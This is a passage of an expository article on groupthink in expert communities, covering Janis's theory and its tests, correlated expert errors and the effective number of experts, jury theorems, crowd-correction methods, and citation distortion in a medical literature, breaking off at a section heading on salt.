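# Groupthink in expert communities: how shared reading and social ties shape judgement

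## What groupthink means, from committees to expert communities

Groupthink is the psychologist Irving Janis's term for the failure of a close-knit group to examine alternatives because its members value agreement. Janis had in mind committees, such as a president and a few advisers. Other writers have since extended the word to expert communities, meaning groups whose members work on the same questions and judge one another's work, such as a research field, a forecasting platform or the professional staff of an institution. The extension matters because outsiders who cannot weigh the evidence themselves, such as a patient or a minister, rely on how many experts agree. That number is a poor guide if the experts have all made the same mistake for the same reason.

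In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies jointly judged that Iraq had mobile factories for making biological weapons. That judgement rested almost entirely on one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had made the factories up. German intelligence had interviewed him, but American officers did not question him until after the invasion. In 2004 a Senate committee blamed "group think" for the wider failure over Iraq's weapons, and a year later a presidential commission set out the reliance on Curveball. But analysts who had never met could also have made the mistake about the factories if they had all read the same reports.

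### Janis's theory

The journalist William H. Whyte coined the word "groupthink" in *Fortune* magazine in 1952, borrowing the style of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Janis, who worked at Yale, coined it again from the same novel in 1971 without citing Whyte, according to Montgomery College's textbook chapter *Groupthink*. He published a book on the subject in 1972 and a revised edition in 1982.

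Janis developed the theory from historical cases. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998), a review of groupthink research, lists the four fiascos he started with: the decision to concentrate on training rather than defence at Pearl Harbor in 1941, the crossing of the 38th parallel into North Korea in 1950, the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, and the escalation in Vietnam from 1964 to 1967. Janis compared these with two decisions he thought were made well, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. In 1982 he added the Watergate cover-up, which he came to regard as his best example.

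The Bay of Pigs shows the mechanism Irving Janis had in mind. Kennedy's new administration inherited the CIA's invasion plan and accepted it with little scrutiny. Arthur Schlesinger Jr., a historian on the president's staff, raised objections and then played down his doubts. Each person who plays down doubts makes the next doubter feel more alone, so a group can look unanimous while several members privately disagree.

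Janis defined groupthink as occurring when members' striving for unanimity comes to "override their motivation to realistically appraise alternative courses of action" (quoted in Rose, 2011, *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*). In the full model, certain conditions create a desire to agree, which leads to symptoms of groupthink. These symptoms accompany defects in how the group decides, and the defects make a bad outcome likely.

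| Part of the model | What Janis listed |
|---|---|
| Antecedent conditions | A cohesive group. Structural faults: insulation from outsiders, a leader who promotes a favoured option, no norm of methodical procedure, members with similar backgrounds and ideology. A provocative situation: high stress from outside threats, or low self-esteem after failures, excessive difficulties or moral dilemmas |
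| Symptoms | Illusion of invulnerability; belief in the group's own morality; rationalising away of warnings; stereotypes of opponents; self-censorship; illusion of unanimity; pressure on dissenters; "mindguards", members who shield the group from unwelcome information |
| Defects in decision-making | Incomplete survey of alternatives; incomplete survey of objectives; failure to examine risks; no second look at rejected options; poor search for information; biased reading of what turns up; no contingency plan |

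Janis placed two restrictions on the term that most later users have dropped. The management scholar Aldag (2022) points out in the critical essay *Groupthink* that Janis meant the theory for "hot" decisions, in which severe threat, often with a shortage of time, pushes people into avoiding unpleasant thoughts. Janis also held that investigators should diagnose groupthink only if they find practically all of the symptoms, along with the antecedents and the defects. Cohesion was central to his theory, and he thought it necessary for groupthink but not sufficient.

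### How the theory fared when tested

Groupthink is widely taught, but few people have tested it. Esser noted that Janis's work had recently been cited more than a hundred times a year, but found only eleven laboratory studies of groupthink in a quarter of a century. Thirteen years later, Rose counted fifteen experiments.

Case studies are more numerous and mostly support the theory, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. Researchers have usually chosen a well-known failure and then looked for symptoms of groupthink in the record. Someone who knows the outcome will find rationalisation and muted doubts in almost any set of minutes, and without comparable successes nobody can tell whether these caused the failure.

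The more careful historical studies tried to avoid this problem. In 1992, Philip Tetlock and colleagues took historians' accounts of ten decisions and scored the group dynamics in each against an ideal profile of groupthink. Their scores matched Janis's sorting of his seven cases into good and bad process. But when they estimated which conditions led to the drive to concur, they found a strong link to structural and procedural faults and only weak links to cohesion and a stressful situation. Clark McCauley, reanalysing Janis's cases in 1989, likewise found that the best predictors of groupthink were insulation, a leader who promotes an option, and homogeneity. All eight decisions on his list came from cohesive groups, but only six involved groupthink.

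McCauley's list had eight entries because he split the Cuban missile crisis in two. Kennedy's advisers first settled quickly on a tough military response, which McCauley classed as groupthink, and then carefully weighed what form it should take. Because much the same people did both, it is hard to see how their cohesion could explain the difference.

The experiments have produced similar results. In a typical one, three to six students spend 20 to 40 minutes on a decision while researchers record them. In 1977, Matie Flowers had groups play school administrators deciding what to do about an ageing teacher who could no longer keep order. Each member held some facts that the others lacked, so Flowers could count how many came out in discussion. Groups under a directive leader mentioned fewer facts and proposed fewer solutions, but it made no difference whether the members were friends or strangers.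 Carrie Leana found in 1985 that members of non-cohesive groups censored themselves more than members of cohesive ones, the opposite of the prediction. Esser also reports a meta-analysis of nine laboratory studies by Brian Mullen and colleagues, who found no overall relationship between cohesion and the quality of decisions. They did find some signs that cohesion was harmful when it meant personal liking and the group was large.

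Won-Woo Park's 2000 study was the most ambitious test of the model, with 64 four-person groups and measures for all 24 variables. Aldag reports that of 23 predicted relationships, two were significant in the direction Janis expected and seven were significant in the opposite direction.

Janis's defenders reasonably reply that students who met that afternoon, unlike a war cabinet, face no consequences if they choose badly. Marlene Turner and colleagues argued that most experimenters had never made their subjects feel like a group. When her team raised both group identity and threat, decisions did get worse, although groups low on both also did badly. The measures of groupthink are poor too. One commercial questionnaire that Esser examined has five questions for each symptom, and the reliability of those sets ranged from 0.02 to 0.46, where 1 is perfect consistency. A null result from such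 a questionnaire is weak evidence against the theory. Esser concluded in 1998 that it was too early to judge the theory as a whole.

But if groupthink appears only among tightly bonded people in a crisis, as this defence implies, then it cannot explain what goes wrong in a research field whose members live on four continents and take ten years to reach a conclusion.

Robert Baron, a social psychologist, took the opposite view in a 2005 review, *So Right It's Wrong*. He agreed with the critics that the evidence, in words quoted by Rose, "has largely failed to support the formulation's more ambitious and controversial predictions". He argued that this was because Janis had identified the symptoms correctly but underestimated how common they are. In Baron's account, suppressed dissent, drift towards a shared position and overconfidence occur in ordinary groups, even those with no special cohesion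 and no emergency. This would account for the weak experimental results, since comparing cohesive and non-cohesive groups will show little difference if both have the symptoms.

Baron therefore holds that what Janis described is common, but that his theory of when it happens is mostly wrong. Aldag partly agrees and accepts that people may use "groupthink" to mean excessive agreement-seeking, but objects that psychologists had documented this decades before Janis. Richard Schanck described in 1932 how each doubter in a group keeps quiet because he believes he is the only one, and Solomon Asch's later experiments showed people conforming to a majority that was obviously wrong. Aldag's objection seems correct, but it does little damage as long as anyone who applies the word to a whole profession admits to using it in this looser sense and does not claim the support of Janis's full model.

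### From a committee to a field

A research field has no agenda, no chair and no moment at which it decides. Martin (2020), in *Law Versus Science*, describes scientific agreement as emerging from claims and counterclaims until all or most researchers agree, with no authority to pronounce a claim true or false. Several parts of Janis's model therefore don't apply, since there is no meeting for a leader to steer and a geologist in Oslo need not feel loyalty to one in Perth. According to Montgomery College's chapter, people in political camps also share a view without ever deliberating together, and the confirmation bias of many individuals may explain their conformity better than groupthink does.

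Other parts of the theory do have counterparts in expert communities, and these are the parts that did best in the tests. A field can be insulated from neighbouring fields, its members can share a training and an outlook, and a few prominent people can make their preferred answer known early, much as a directive leader does. Cohesion, the condition that failed in the tests, is mostly absent from a scattered profession. The theory therefore fits expert communities better than one might expect, but only as an analogy. The experiments studied a handful of people in a room for half an hour, so they cannot show that insulation or homogeneity has the same effect among five thousand specialists.

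Institutions with professional staffs fall somewhere in between, since they hold meetings and have bosses but also recruit, read and publish like a field. The best-known example is the International Monetary Fund, whose own evaluators blamed its failure to foresee the 2008 crisis partly on groupthink.

### Three routes to the same opinion

Members of an expert community can come to read similar work, use similar methods and make similar assumptions, which is called epistemic homogeneity. This happens in three ways.

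One source of agreement is shared information. Experts read the same papers or rely on the same data, as the analysts relied on Curveball, and each draws the natural conclusion alone. Another is social influence, where people move towards colleagues' opinions because they take those opinions as evidence or because disagreeing could hurt them. The last is selection, where the community admits and keeps people who already think alike, while others never join or eventually leave. Daniel Klein and Charlotta Stern made this kind of argument in a 2009 paper on groupthink in academia, which emphasised departments' majority decisions, though Rose classes their argument as theoretical.

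Bang and Frith (2017), in *Making better decisions in groups*, write that group members lose their independence either by being alike or by adapting to one another. Experts are independent when knowing one expert's error doesn't help predict another's. When they lose that independence, their errors become correlated, meaning that several experts tend to be wrong in the same direction on the same questions.

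The routes are hard to tell apart in real data. Suppose forty economists at a central bank all forecast steady growth. They may have read the same staff report or followed the chief economist, or the bank may have hired them all from departments that teach one kind of model. Any of these would produce forty matching forecasts. Dates are of limited help. If one economist publishes in March and another agrees in April, the second may have copied the first or may have read the same statistics a month later. Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas showed in 2011 that even complete dates would not solve the problem if people form ties with others who resemble them in ways the researcher has not measured. In that case, observational data on who knows whom and who believes what cannot, in general, separate influence from prior similarity without strong assumptions.

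The routes also reinforce one another. A department that hires from one school of thought will assign that school's papers, and its junior members will hear the same opinion at lunch. An experimenter can isolate influence by assigning strangers to groups at random, which removes selection, then giving them known information and varying who sees whose answers. However, the tasks and people in such experiments may not resemble those in a profession.

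The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A secret ballot helps when people publicly agree with the group but privately doubt it. McCauley thought members had such doubts in two of his six groupthink decisions, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam, and that in the other four they had sincerely come to believe the group's view. A secret ballot would not have helped in those four cases or with Curveball.

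### When agreement is justified

None of this makes agreement suspicious in itself. Chemists' consensus on the periodic table is sound, although all three routes contribute to it. They learned the table from similar textbooks, and they would think poorly of a colleague who rejected it.

A better test is whether the experts would have disagreed if the claim were false. For that to happen, the observations would have to be different, they would have to reach the experts, and the experts would have to change their minds and say so. If all three conditions hold, the experts' agreement depends on whether the claim is true, and an outsider can rely on it. If any of them fails, the experts would have agreed anyway. The judgement about Iraq's mobile factories fails the second condition, because the factories did not exist and nothing in the analysts' single stream of reports could have revealed this.

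Nobody can rerun history with different evidence, so people look for signs that a group's agreement depends on the evidence. One sign is support from several lines of inquiry, since one bad instrument or one dishonest informant cannot corrupt them all. In a 2019 Bloomberg Opinion column, the science columnist Faye Flam distinguished this kind of consensus from groupthink. Her examples were the structure of DNA, relativity and the basic physics of the greenhouse effect, which independent and even isolated researchers had helped to establish. Another sign is a record of changing views. Geologists rejected continental drift for forty years, a delay that Bang and Frith attribute to prior theoretical commitments, then accepted it in the 1960s when surveys of the sea floor gave them new evidence. They did respond to evidence, but an outsider who trusted their agreement in 1940 would have been misled.

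Applying the test takes some care, because experts should not change their minds at every contrary result. Most scientists demand far stronger evidence for telepathy than for an ordinary claim, which is reasonable given everything else they know. Refusing to accept one surprising paper is therefore weak evidence of groupthink. The evidence is stronger when no realistic body of findings would change the community's view, or when such findings exist but cannot reach its members. The shared belief may still be true, but the experts' agreement is no longer a reason to believe it.

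### Bubbles and echo chambers

*Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, a 2020 paper by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, distinguishes two reasons why evidence can fail to reach or persuade a group. In an epistemic bubble, other relevant voices are missing. This can happen without anyone intending it, because people read what their friends read and some sources never come up. Members of an echo chamber may hear the other voices, but they have learned to distrust them.

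Exposure to the missing work can burst a bubble, because its members can assess that work like any other. But exposure may strengthen an echo chamber, because its members expect outsiders to attack them and have an explanation ready, so each attack confirms what they were told. Someone who mistakes an echo chamber for a bubble will keep presenting contrary evidence without understanding why it makes things worse.

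This is awkward to apply to experts, because every specialist community trusts its members more than outsiders, usually for good reason. Astronomers who ignore astrologers, for example, are not in an echo chamber in any worrying sense. Nguyen's definition helps by also requiring that members accept a core set of beliefs, including those that justify distrusting everyone else. A field that admits people for their competence and lets them attack its central claims does not meet this condition, but one that treats doubt about those claims as proof of incompetence comes close.

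Real cases can be mixed. Some CIA officers doubted Curveball before the war. The policymakers who never heard those doubts were in something like a bubble, which a single memo might have burst. The analysts who heard the doubts and still believed him had a different problem, but dismissing one warning falls well short of the settled distrust of outsiders that Nguyen describes.

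## How much agreement is worth when experts share sources

Agreement among twenty experts who have read the same reports is weaker evidence than agreement among twenty independent experts, though it is usually stronger evidence than one expert's opinion. In simple cases, we can calculate how much weaker.

### The effective number of experts

Suppose n experts each estimate a quantity, such as next year's inflation rate, and an outsider averages their estimates. Assume the experts are equally accurate and none estimates too high or too low on average. Each expert's error then has the same variance, σ², which is the expected squared error of a single estimate. Let ρ be the correlation between any two experts' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if everyone always makes the same error.

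To get the variance of the average, add up all the variances and covariances and divide by n². There are n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², so:

variance of the average = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

For m independent experts the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of experts, meaning the number of fully independent experts whose average would be as precise:

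effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Clemen and Winkler (1985) applied this to expert opinion in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showing that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. If the correlation ρ is 0.3, twenty experts count as 20/6.7, or about 3, independent experts. A twenty-first raises the total by less than 0.02. The total never exceeds 1/ρ, here about 3.3, however many more join. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, call it surprising how little another correlated expert usually adds.

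| Number of experts | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

An expert from elsewhere can add much more than another from the same group. Suppose twenty experts have errors that correlate at ρ = 0.3, and they are joined by an equally accurate expert whose errors are unrelated to theirs. Optimal weighting raises the effective number of independent experts from 3 to 4. A simple average of all twenty-one estimates raises it only to about 3.3, because the new expert's estimate gets just one twenty-first of the weight.

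Dividing a community can also raise its effective number of independent experts. Twenty experts at ρ = 0.5 count as 1.9 independent experts. If they are split into two groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group and 0.1 between the groups, they count as 3.1. Each expert's correlations with everyone, including herself, then add up to 6.5 (1 for herself, plus nine colleagues at 0.5 and ten outsiders at 0.1), and the effective number is 20/6.5.

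This assumes that the experts are as accurate apart as they were together. If separation raised each expert's expected squared error by more than about 60 per cent, the undivided community would do better. *Optimal Forecasting Groups* has a related result for groups that mix several types of forecaster, where forecasters of the same type make similar errors. The most accurate type should make up most of a small group, but the type whose members' errors are least similar should make up most of a large one.

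Outsiders rarely know ρ. Gaba, in *Question the Consensus of Experts*, suggests that ten similar experts may give the same information as two or three independent ones, which would mean a ρ between roughly 0.26 and 0.44. He also cites an average correlation of 0.6 between managers' sales forecasts, which would make ten managers equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. But accurate forecasts also correlate, because they follow the same facts. In the formula, ρ is the correlation between errors, which may well be lower.

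Measuring how much agreement is worth takes many questions with known answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports this measurement for a panel of nine AI language models used as judges. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5 per cent of the total, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Human panels seldom answer enough scored questions for a comparable estimate, so a figure for a particular research field is usually a guess.

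### What averaging cannot remove

Errors that experts share do not show up in the spread of their answers. With twenty experts and ρ = 0.3, an outsider who calculates a margin of error from the spread, as if the answers were independent, gets a margin about a third of the right size. Gaba and two colleagues tested what this mistake costs a seller who must order stock using several forecasts. Their method, which allowed for correlation, gave more cautious assessments than existing methods and in some cases raised expected profit by more than 20 per cent.

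A constant bias shared by every expert is worse. Suppose every economist on a panel relies on a price index that runs two points too high. Each estimate is then two points too high, and so is the average, however many economists join. If each estimate is the truth plus a common bias b plus an individual error, the average is the truth plus b plus the average individual error, and only the last term shrinks as people join. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) derives the same result for committees that rate candidates. The effective number does not reflect such a bias, because a correlation measures only how errors vary around their own averages. A track record would reveal a constant bias, but there is none for a one-off question, such as whether Iraq had mobile weapons factories.

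There is also an exact identity for any single set of estimates, which the social scientist Scott Page calls the diversity prediction theorem:

crowd error = average individual error − diversity

Crowd error here is the squared error of the average estimate. Average individual error is the mean of the individuals' squared errors, and diversity is the mean squared distance of the estimates from their own average. Suppose a depot holds 100 tanks, and three analysts estimate 90, 105 and 120. Their average is 105, so the crowd error is 25. Their squared errors are 100, 25 and 400, so the average individual error is 175. Their squared distances from 105 are 225, 0 and 225, so the diversity is 150. The crowd error equals the average individual error minus the diversity (175 − 150 = 25).

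Since diversity cannot be negative, the crowd error is never larger than the average individual error. Greater diversity reduces the crowd error only if the average individual error rises by less than diversity does. Had the analysts said 104, 105 and 106, diversity would have been below 1 and the crowd error would still have been 25, because the average individual error would have fallen too, from 175 to about 26. The identity also covers the biased price index. If a false report led all three analysts to add ten tanks to their first estimates, diversity would stay at 150 while the crowd error rose from 25 to 225.

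### Juries that hear the same witness

For the many questions put to experts that have a yes-or-no answer, the usual starting point is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that each member of a jury has the same probability of being right, above one half, and is right or wrong independently of the others. Then the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the jury and approaches one. If each member is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of eleven is right about 75 per cent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent.

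The independence assumption is much harder to satisfy than it looks. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann point out in *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a secret ballot is not enough to secure it. Jurors who never speak to one another have still heard the same witnesses, and they may share concepts and methods or sit in the same hot room. If one juror is wrong, it is more likely that a witness was misleading, and therefore that the other jurors are wrong too. In *Independent opinions?* (2013), they distinguished four notions of independence and showed that which one applies depends on what evidence people share and how they influence one another.

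The political scientist Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that a majority can still outperform its typical member when votes are correlated, provided the average correlation is low enough. But such a group no longer approaches certainty as it grows. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove a version of the jury theorem in which jurors are more often competent than not but the shared evidence sometimes misleads them. As the jury grows, its chance of being right still rises, but only towards the probability that the evidence points the right way (plus half the probability that it points neither way).

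Suppose the shared evidence is good in 80 per cent of cases and misleading in the rest. Each juror is right with probability 0.7 when the evidence is good and 0.3 when it is misleading, so one juror is right 62 per cent of the time. A majority vote among eleven jurors is right about 75 per cent of the time, and among a million, 80 per cent. If the jurors were independent and each still right 62 per cent of the time, a majority vote among a million would almost never be wrong.

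Unanimous agreement is much weaker evidence when experts share sources than when they judge independently. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels of fourteen advisers, each right 70 per cent of the time. Independent advisers would be unanimously wrong about once in twenty million questions. The simulation gives each adviser an underlying score that determines whether the answer is right. When the correlation between those scores is 0.2, the panel is unanimously wrong about once in 2,000 questions, and when it is 0.5, about once in 66. Unanimity is still good evidence at those rates.

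The value of consulting more experts depends on whether they bring more evidence or only more readings of the same evidence. Twenty radiologists looking at one blurred scan can correct one another's slips, but they cannot find a tumour that does not show on it. If twenty laboratories each run their own test, each adds evidence, but Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that something common to all the tests, such as an unusual feature of the patient's physiology, could make them all unreliable.

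### Whether extra believers add evidence

Philosophers have argued about the extreme case, in which people believe something only because somebody else does. Alvin Goldman, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), asked how a novice should choose between rival experts, and whether it should matter which side has more supporters. He used the term "non-discriminating reflector" for someone who is just as likely to share another person's belief when it is false as when it is true, such as a guru's devoted disciple. Goldman argued that once the novice knows what the guru thinks, learning that the disciple agrees should not make the novice any more confident that the guru is right.

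The argument rests on Bayes' rule. If the novice starts at even odds, and the guru backs 80 per cent of true claims and 20 per cent of false ones, the guru's support moves the odds to 4 to 1. A follower's agreement multiplies those odds by the probability that he agrees if the guru is right, divided by the probability that he agrees if the guru is wrong. For the disciple that ratio is 1, so the odds don't change. For a follower who accepts 95 per cent of the guru's true claims but only 70 per cent of the false ones, it is about 1.4, and the odds rise to 5.4 to 1. A second, independent expert as good as the guru would raise them to 16 to 1. Goldman therefore did not require full independence, because an extra believer adds some support as long as he is at least slightly more likely to accept the guru's true claims than the false ones.

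David Coady objected in *When Experts Disagree* (2006) that even followers who check nothing may have chosen whom to follow. If a hundred people looked for a reliable weather forecaster and chose the same one, their choice is some evidence that the forecaster is good, and hence that tomorrow's forecast is right. This seems correct if the novice is unsure how reliable the forecaster is, but then the followers do not meet Goldman's definition, because they are more likely to have picked a forecaster who gets things right. If the novice already knows the forecaster's record, the followers add no evidence. If they all relied on the same reputation, their choices are also correlated, so additional followers soon add little.

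Jennifer Lackey replies, in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013), that someone can get a belief entirely from another person and still have assessed that source, watched for signs of error and taken responsibility for accepting the claim. Lackey calls this autonomous dependence and holds that such a person's agreement can count. Someone who would have believed anything the guru said is hardly an expert. This does not change Goldman's arithmetic but limits its use, because a physicist who relies on a colleague's measurement would usually notice an absurd result. She might not notice a 5 per cent error, so how much her agreement adds depends on the kind of error.

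### When a common source helps

Experts share sources because it makes each of them more accurate, a benefit this section has so far left out. Suppose twenty geologists estimate the size of an oil field, in billions of barrels, each from her own independent survey. Each estimate has an expected squared error of 4, so their average has an expected squared error of 4/20, or 0.2.

Now the government publishes a better survey with an expected squared error of 1. Each geologist sensibly gives it 80 per cent of the weight and her own survey 20 per cent, and her expected squared error drops from 4 to 0.8. Anyone who consults a single geologist is much better off. But the geologists' errors now have a correlation of 0.8, so the expected squared error of their average rises from 0.2 to about 0.65. Consistent with this, *Harnessing the wisdom of crowds* (2020) reports that independent forecasts produced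 a more accurate consensus in experiments on the earnings-forecasting site Estimize.

The result depends on the size of the group and the quality of the source. With fewer than six geologists, the government survey would have improved the average as well, because the errors in so few private surveys don't cancel out very well. The government survey would also improve the average of all twenty if it were about as accurate as their private surveys combined. A medical specialty with one very large clinical trial is in roughly this position, and its doctors would be foolish to ignore the trial to keep their opinions diverse.

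Experts can also share all their evidence. If all twenty geologists publish their surveys, each can combine them with the government's and reach an expected squared error of about 0.17, lower than any figure above. They will then all give the same answer, so their errors will correlate perfectly and their effective number will be 1. A low effective number therefore means that a second opinion from the same community adds little to the first, but it doesn't show that the community judges badly.

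Dietrich and Spiekermann make a similar case for deliberation. When people explain their reasons, their judgements become more alike, but each person now draws on a wider range of sources, including some that only others had used before. Dietrich and Spiekermann conjecture that this usually makes individuals more competent, with exceptions such as groups that share misleading evidence or follow a bad opinion leader.

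### Correcting an average for shared information

The geologists' average got worse because the outsider's way of combining their estimates gave too much weight to the government survey. The survey contributed to all twenty estimates, so it had 80 per cent of the weight in the average when it should have had about 17 per cent. An outsider who cannot see the surveys can still correct for some of this by asking each expert one more question.

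*Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared* (Palley and Soll, 2019) describes a method in which each judge gives an estimate and a guess at the others' average estimate. Suppose the government survey puts the oil field at 10 billion barrels and the private surveys average 12. The geologists' own estimates then average 10.4. Each geologist knows that her colleagues have read the government survey too, but she has little idea what their private surveys found, so her guess at their average estimate stays even closer to 10. These guesses average 10.08. The average estimate is 0.32 higher than the average guess, which indicates that the private information points to a higher figure than the shared information does.

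Minimal pivoting, the simplest version of the method, adds the gap to the average once and gives 10.72. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) proposes adding it twice, which gives 11.04, and proves that in large crowds this is the largest multiple that never does worse, in expectation, than the simple average. Both results fall short of the estimate of about 11.7 that someone who could see every survey would give. Reaching that estimate would require knowing how many experts have private information and how good it is.

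Rilling compared the methods on data from twelve experiments. Minimal pivoting and Rilling's version both had a lower error than the simple average in all twelve, but the size of the improvement varied greatly. Minimal pivoting cut the typical error by 29 per cent in an experiment where everyone saw some shared coin flips and some private ones, by about 5 per cent when people guessed the calories in pictured meals, and by less than 2 per cent for college basketball games. The coin experiments were built to match the theory, so the smaller gains are probably a better guide to ordinary use. Even with coins, Palley and Soll found that people's answers drifted towards 50 per cent, perhaps because they expected coins to be fair. Pivoting helped most when the coin was nearly fair and least when it was heavily biased.

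For questions with a fixed set of answers, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, meaning the one that is more popular than people predicted. They asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people said yes because they knew it was a large, historic city in the state. Those who said no mostly knew that the capital is Harrisburg, but expected to be outnumbered. Both groups therefore predicted many yes votes. The share of yes votes was lower than predicted, so the correct answer, "no", was surprisingly popular. Weighting the votes by confidence would not have helped, because the two groups were about equally sure.

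Across 490 questions, the surprisingly popular rule made 21 per cent fewer errors than majority vote. It made 48 per cent fewer on state capitals and 14 per cent fewer on general knowledge. The art-price results show how a crowd can count shared knowledge many times over. Everyone knows that expensive works are rare, so each judge leans towards a low price. Faced with a $100,000 work, the average art professional had a 30 per cent chance of putting it above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10 per cent of the time. Under the surprisingly popular rule, about a quarter of the votes was enough to put a work above $30,000.

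On future events the rule has done less well. Lee, Danileiko and Vi, in *Corrigendum for “Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method*, corrected an earlier analysis of American football predictions by self-described experts. The rule had picked 170 winners in 256 games, not 174. That beat 69 of the 94 individual media pundits, but it was slightly worse than picking whichever team most of the pundits favoured. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, ran three preregistered tests:

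| Predictions | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|
| Football, all students | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| Football, most knowledgeable students | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| US elections, all participants | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| US elections, most knowledgeable participants | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| Basketball, mostly well-informed fans | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The advantage among knowledgeable people was only a few games or races in each test, so it could be luck. A forecasting website's statistical models did better than the rule in all three tests. The results were probably weaker partly because nobody knows in advance who will win a game or race, whereas some people do know facts such as the capital of Pennsylvania.

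Both methods depend on somebody having information the others lack. If every analyst has read only Curveball's reports, each will expect the rest to agree, so the predictions will match the votes and the correction will not change the answer.

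## How a shared literature narrows what experts consider

Adjusting the average of experts' judgements cannot recover evidence that nobody in their community has seen. In a research field, that evidence may well have been published. Few people read everything on a subject, and many find older papers through the reference lists of newer ones, so what earlier authors cited affects what later ones know.

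### From first paper to accepted fact

Inclusion body myositis is a muscle disease. By 2007, at least 200 journal articles had called it likely or certain that patients' muscle fibres produce β-amyloid, the protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures them. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced how this belief spread. He collected every statement about it from the English-language papers in PubMed, a database of medical research, and the citations given to support them. The resulting network had 242 papers and 675 citations.

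Only ten of those papers reported data on whether the protein or its precursors were abnormally present in patients' muscle. The four that supported the belief all came from one laboratory. Two of them probably reported mostly the same data, and none of the four gave figures for how many fibres were affected.

The other six papers weakened or contradicted the belief. Three independent laboratories had examined a total of 35 patients. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the rest, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. The laboratory behind the supportive papers had itself found two of the molecules in regenerating muscle from patients with every other muscle disease it examined, which suggests that these molecules accompany muscle repair in general.

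Later authors cited the two sets of papers very unequally:

| | Four supportive papers | Six critical papers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all 214 citations to the ten papers | 94% | 6% |
| Citations in papers on animal and cell models of the disease | 31 | 1 |
| Citations in nine funded grant proposals | 20 | 3, two of which misreported the findings |

In one of the six critical papers, the researchers reported that immune cells invading the muscle also made β-amyloid, including in other inflammatory muscle diseases. They never cited this result, though they cited other data papers on β-amyloid 104 times.

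Authors stopped mentioning the critical data, although nobody had published a rebuttal of them. Review articles played a large part in this. Greenberg counted the chains of references that lead from one paper to the next and found that 95 per cent of them passed through four reviews by a single research group. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold to 636, while critical ones reached only 21.

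Some authors also changed the meaning of what they cited. In one supportive paper, researchers wrote that β-amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease, but a later paper cited them as stating outright that the deposits come first. Of the 37 citations given for the idea that the protein builds up early, nine were to papers that contained nothing about timing. Three later papers cited another study as confirmation, although its researchers had found no β-amyloid or precursor protein in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two.

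The number of papers repeating the belief was very weak evidence for it, because the supporting data came from one laboratory. Some 200 articles therefore relied on roughly one independent source. Greenberg did not test whether the belief was true, and authors can cite badly in support of a correct claim.

Greenberg also simulated a network in which every author who supported the belief had cited the available critical data as well. Five of the six critical papers became central to the network, and he concluded that belief would have been evenly balanced without the bias. That conclusion is too strong because adding references to a paper is bound to make it more central, and specialists who read the critical papers might have found reasons to discount them.

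Greenberg suggests that the field may have been in an information cascade, in which people follow earlier choices regardless of their own evidence. This fits the laboratory that stopped citing its own awkward result. It fits most of the others less well, because they had no data of their own to set aside, and he thinks many may not have known the critical papers existed. They were in something closer to Nguyen's epistemic bubble. In theory, a cascade built on poor evidence collapses quickly once somebody exposes it, but Greenberg notes that contradicted claims in medicine can persist.

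### How contrary evidence drops out

One network cannot show how common this is, and researchers are more likely to map a literature they already suspect. There is at least one similar case, in surgery to remove tumours that have spread from the bowel to the lungs. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer*, a critical review of this surgery, describes a citation network that starts from 51 follow-up studies. Those studies cited one another heavily, but an article that questioned whether the operation works received only two citations.

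Researchers can overlook contrary evidence without meaning to mislead anyone. *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, a published lecture, gives an example from the lecturer's own work on the genetics of children's language problems. In talks, the lecturer used to cite three twin studies that pointed to a strong genetic component, but for a year or two left out a fourth, from 2005, that had very different results. The lecturer had worked with the people who ran the fourth study, yet noticed the omission only when writing a review. After forming a clear view, the lecturer found it hard to remember a result that didn't fit.

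Incentives also narrow what experts consider. Greenberg points out that a positive result leads to further papers, while a negative one gives its authors little more to write about. American medical funders also expect a grant proposal to have a strong hypothesis based on the current literature, which is easier to supply if the applicant accepts what that literature says.

Copied citations make this narrowing harder to see. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework* describes how an author can learn of a paper through a second paper and then cite only the original. If the second paper misreported the original, the error spreads. A reader who sees ten such citations will assume that ten people consulted the original, when they may all have relied on the same summary.

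### Two literatures on salt

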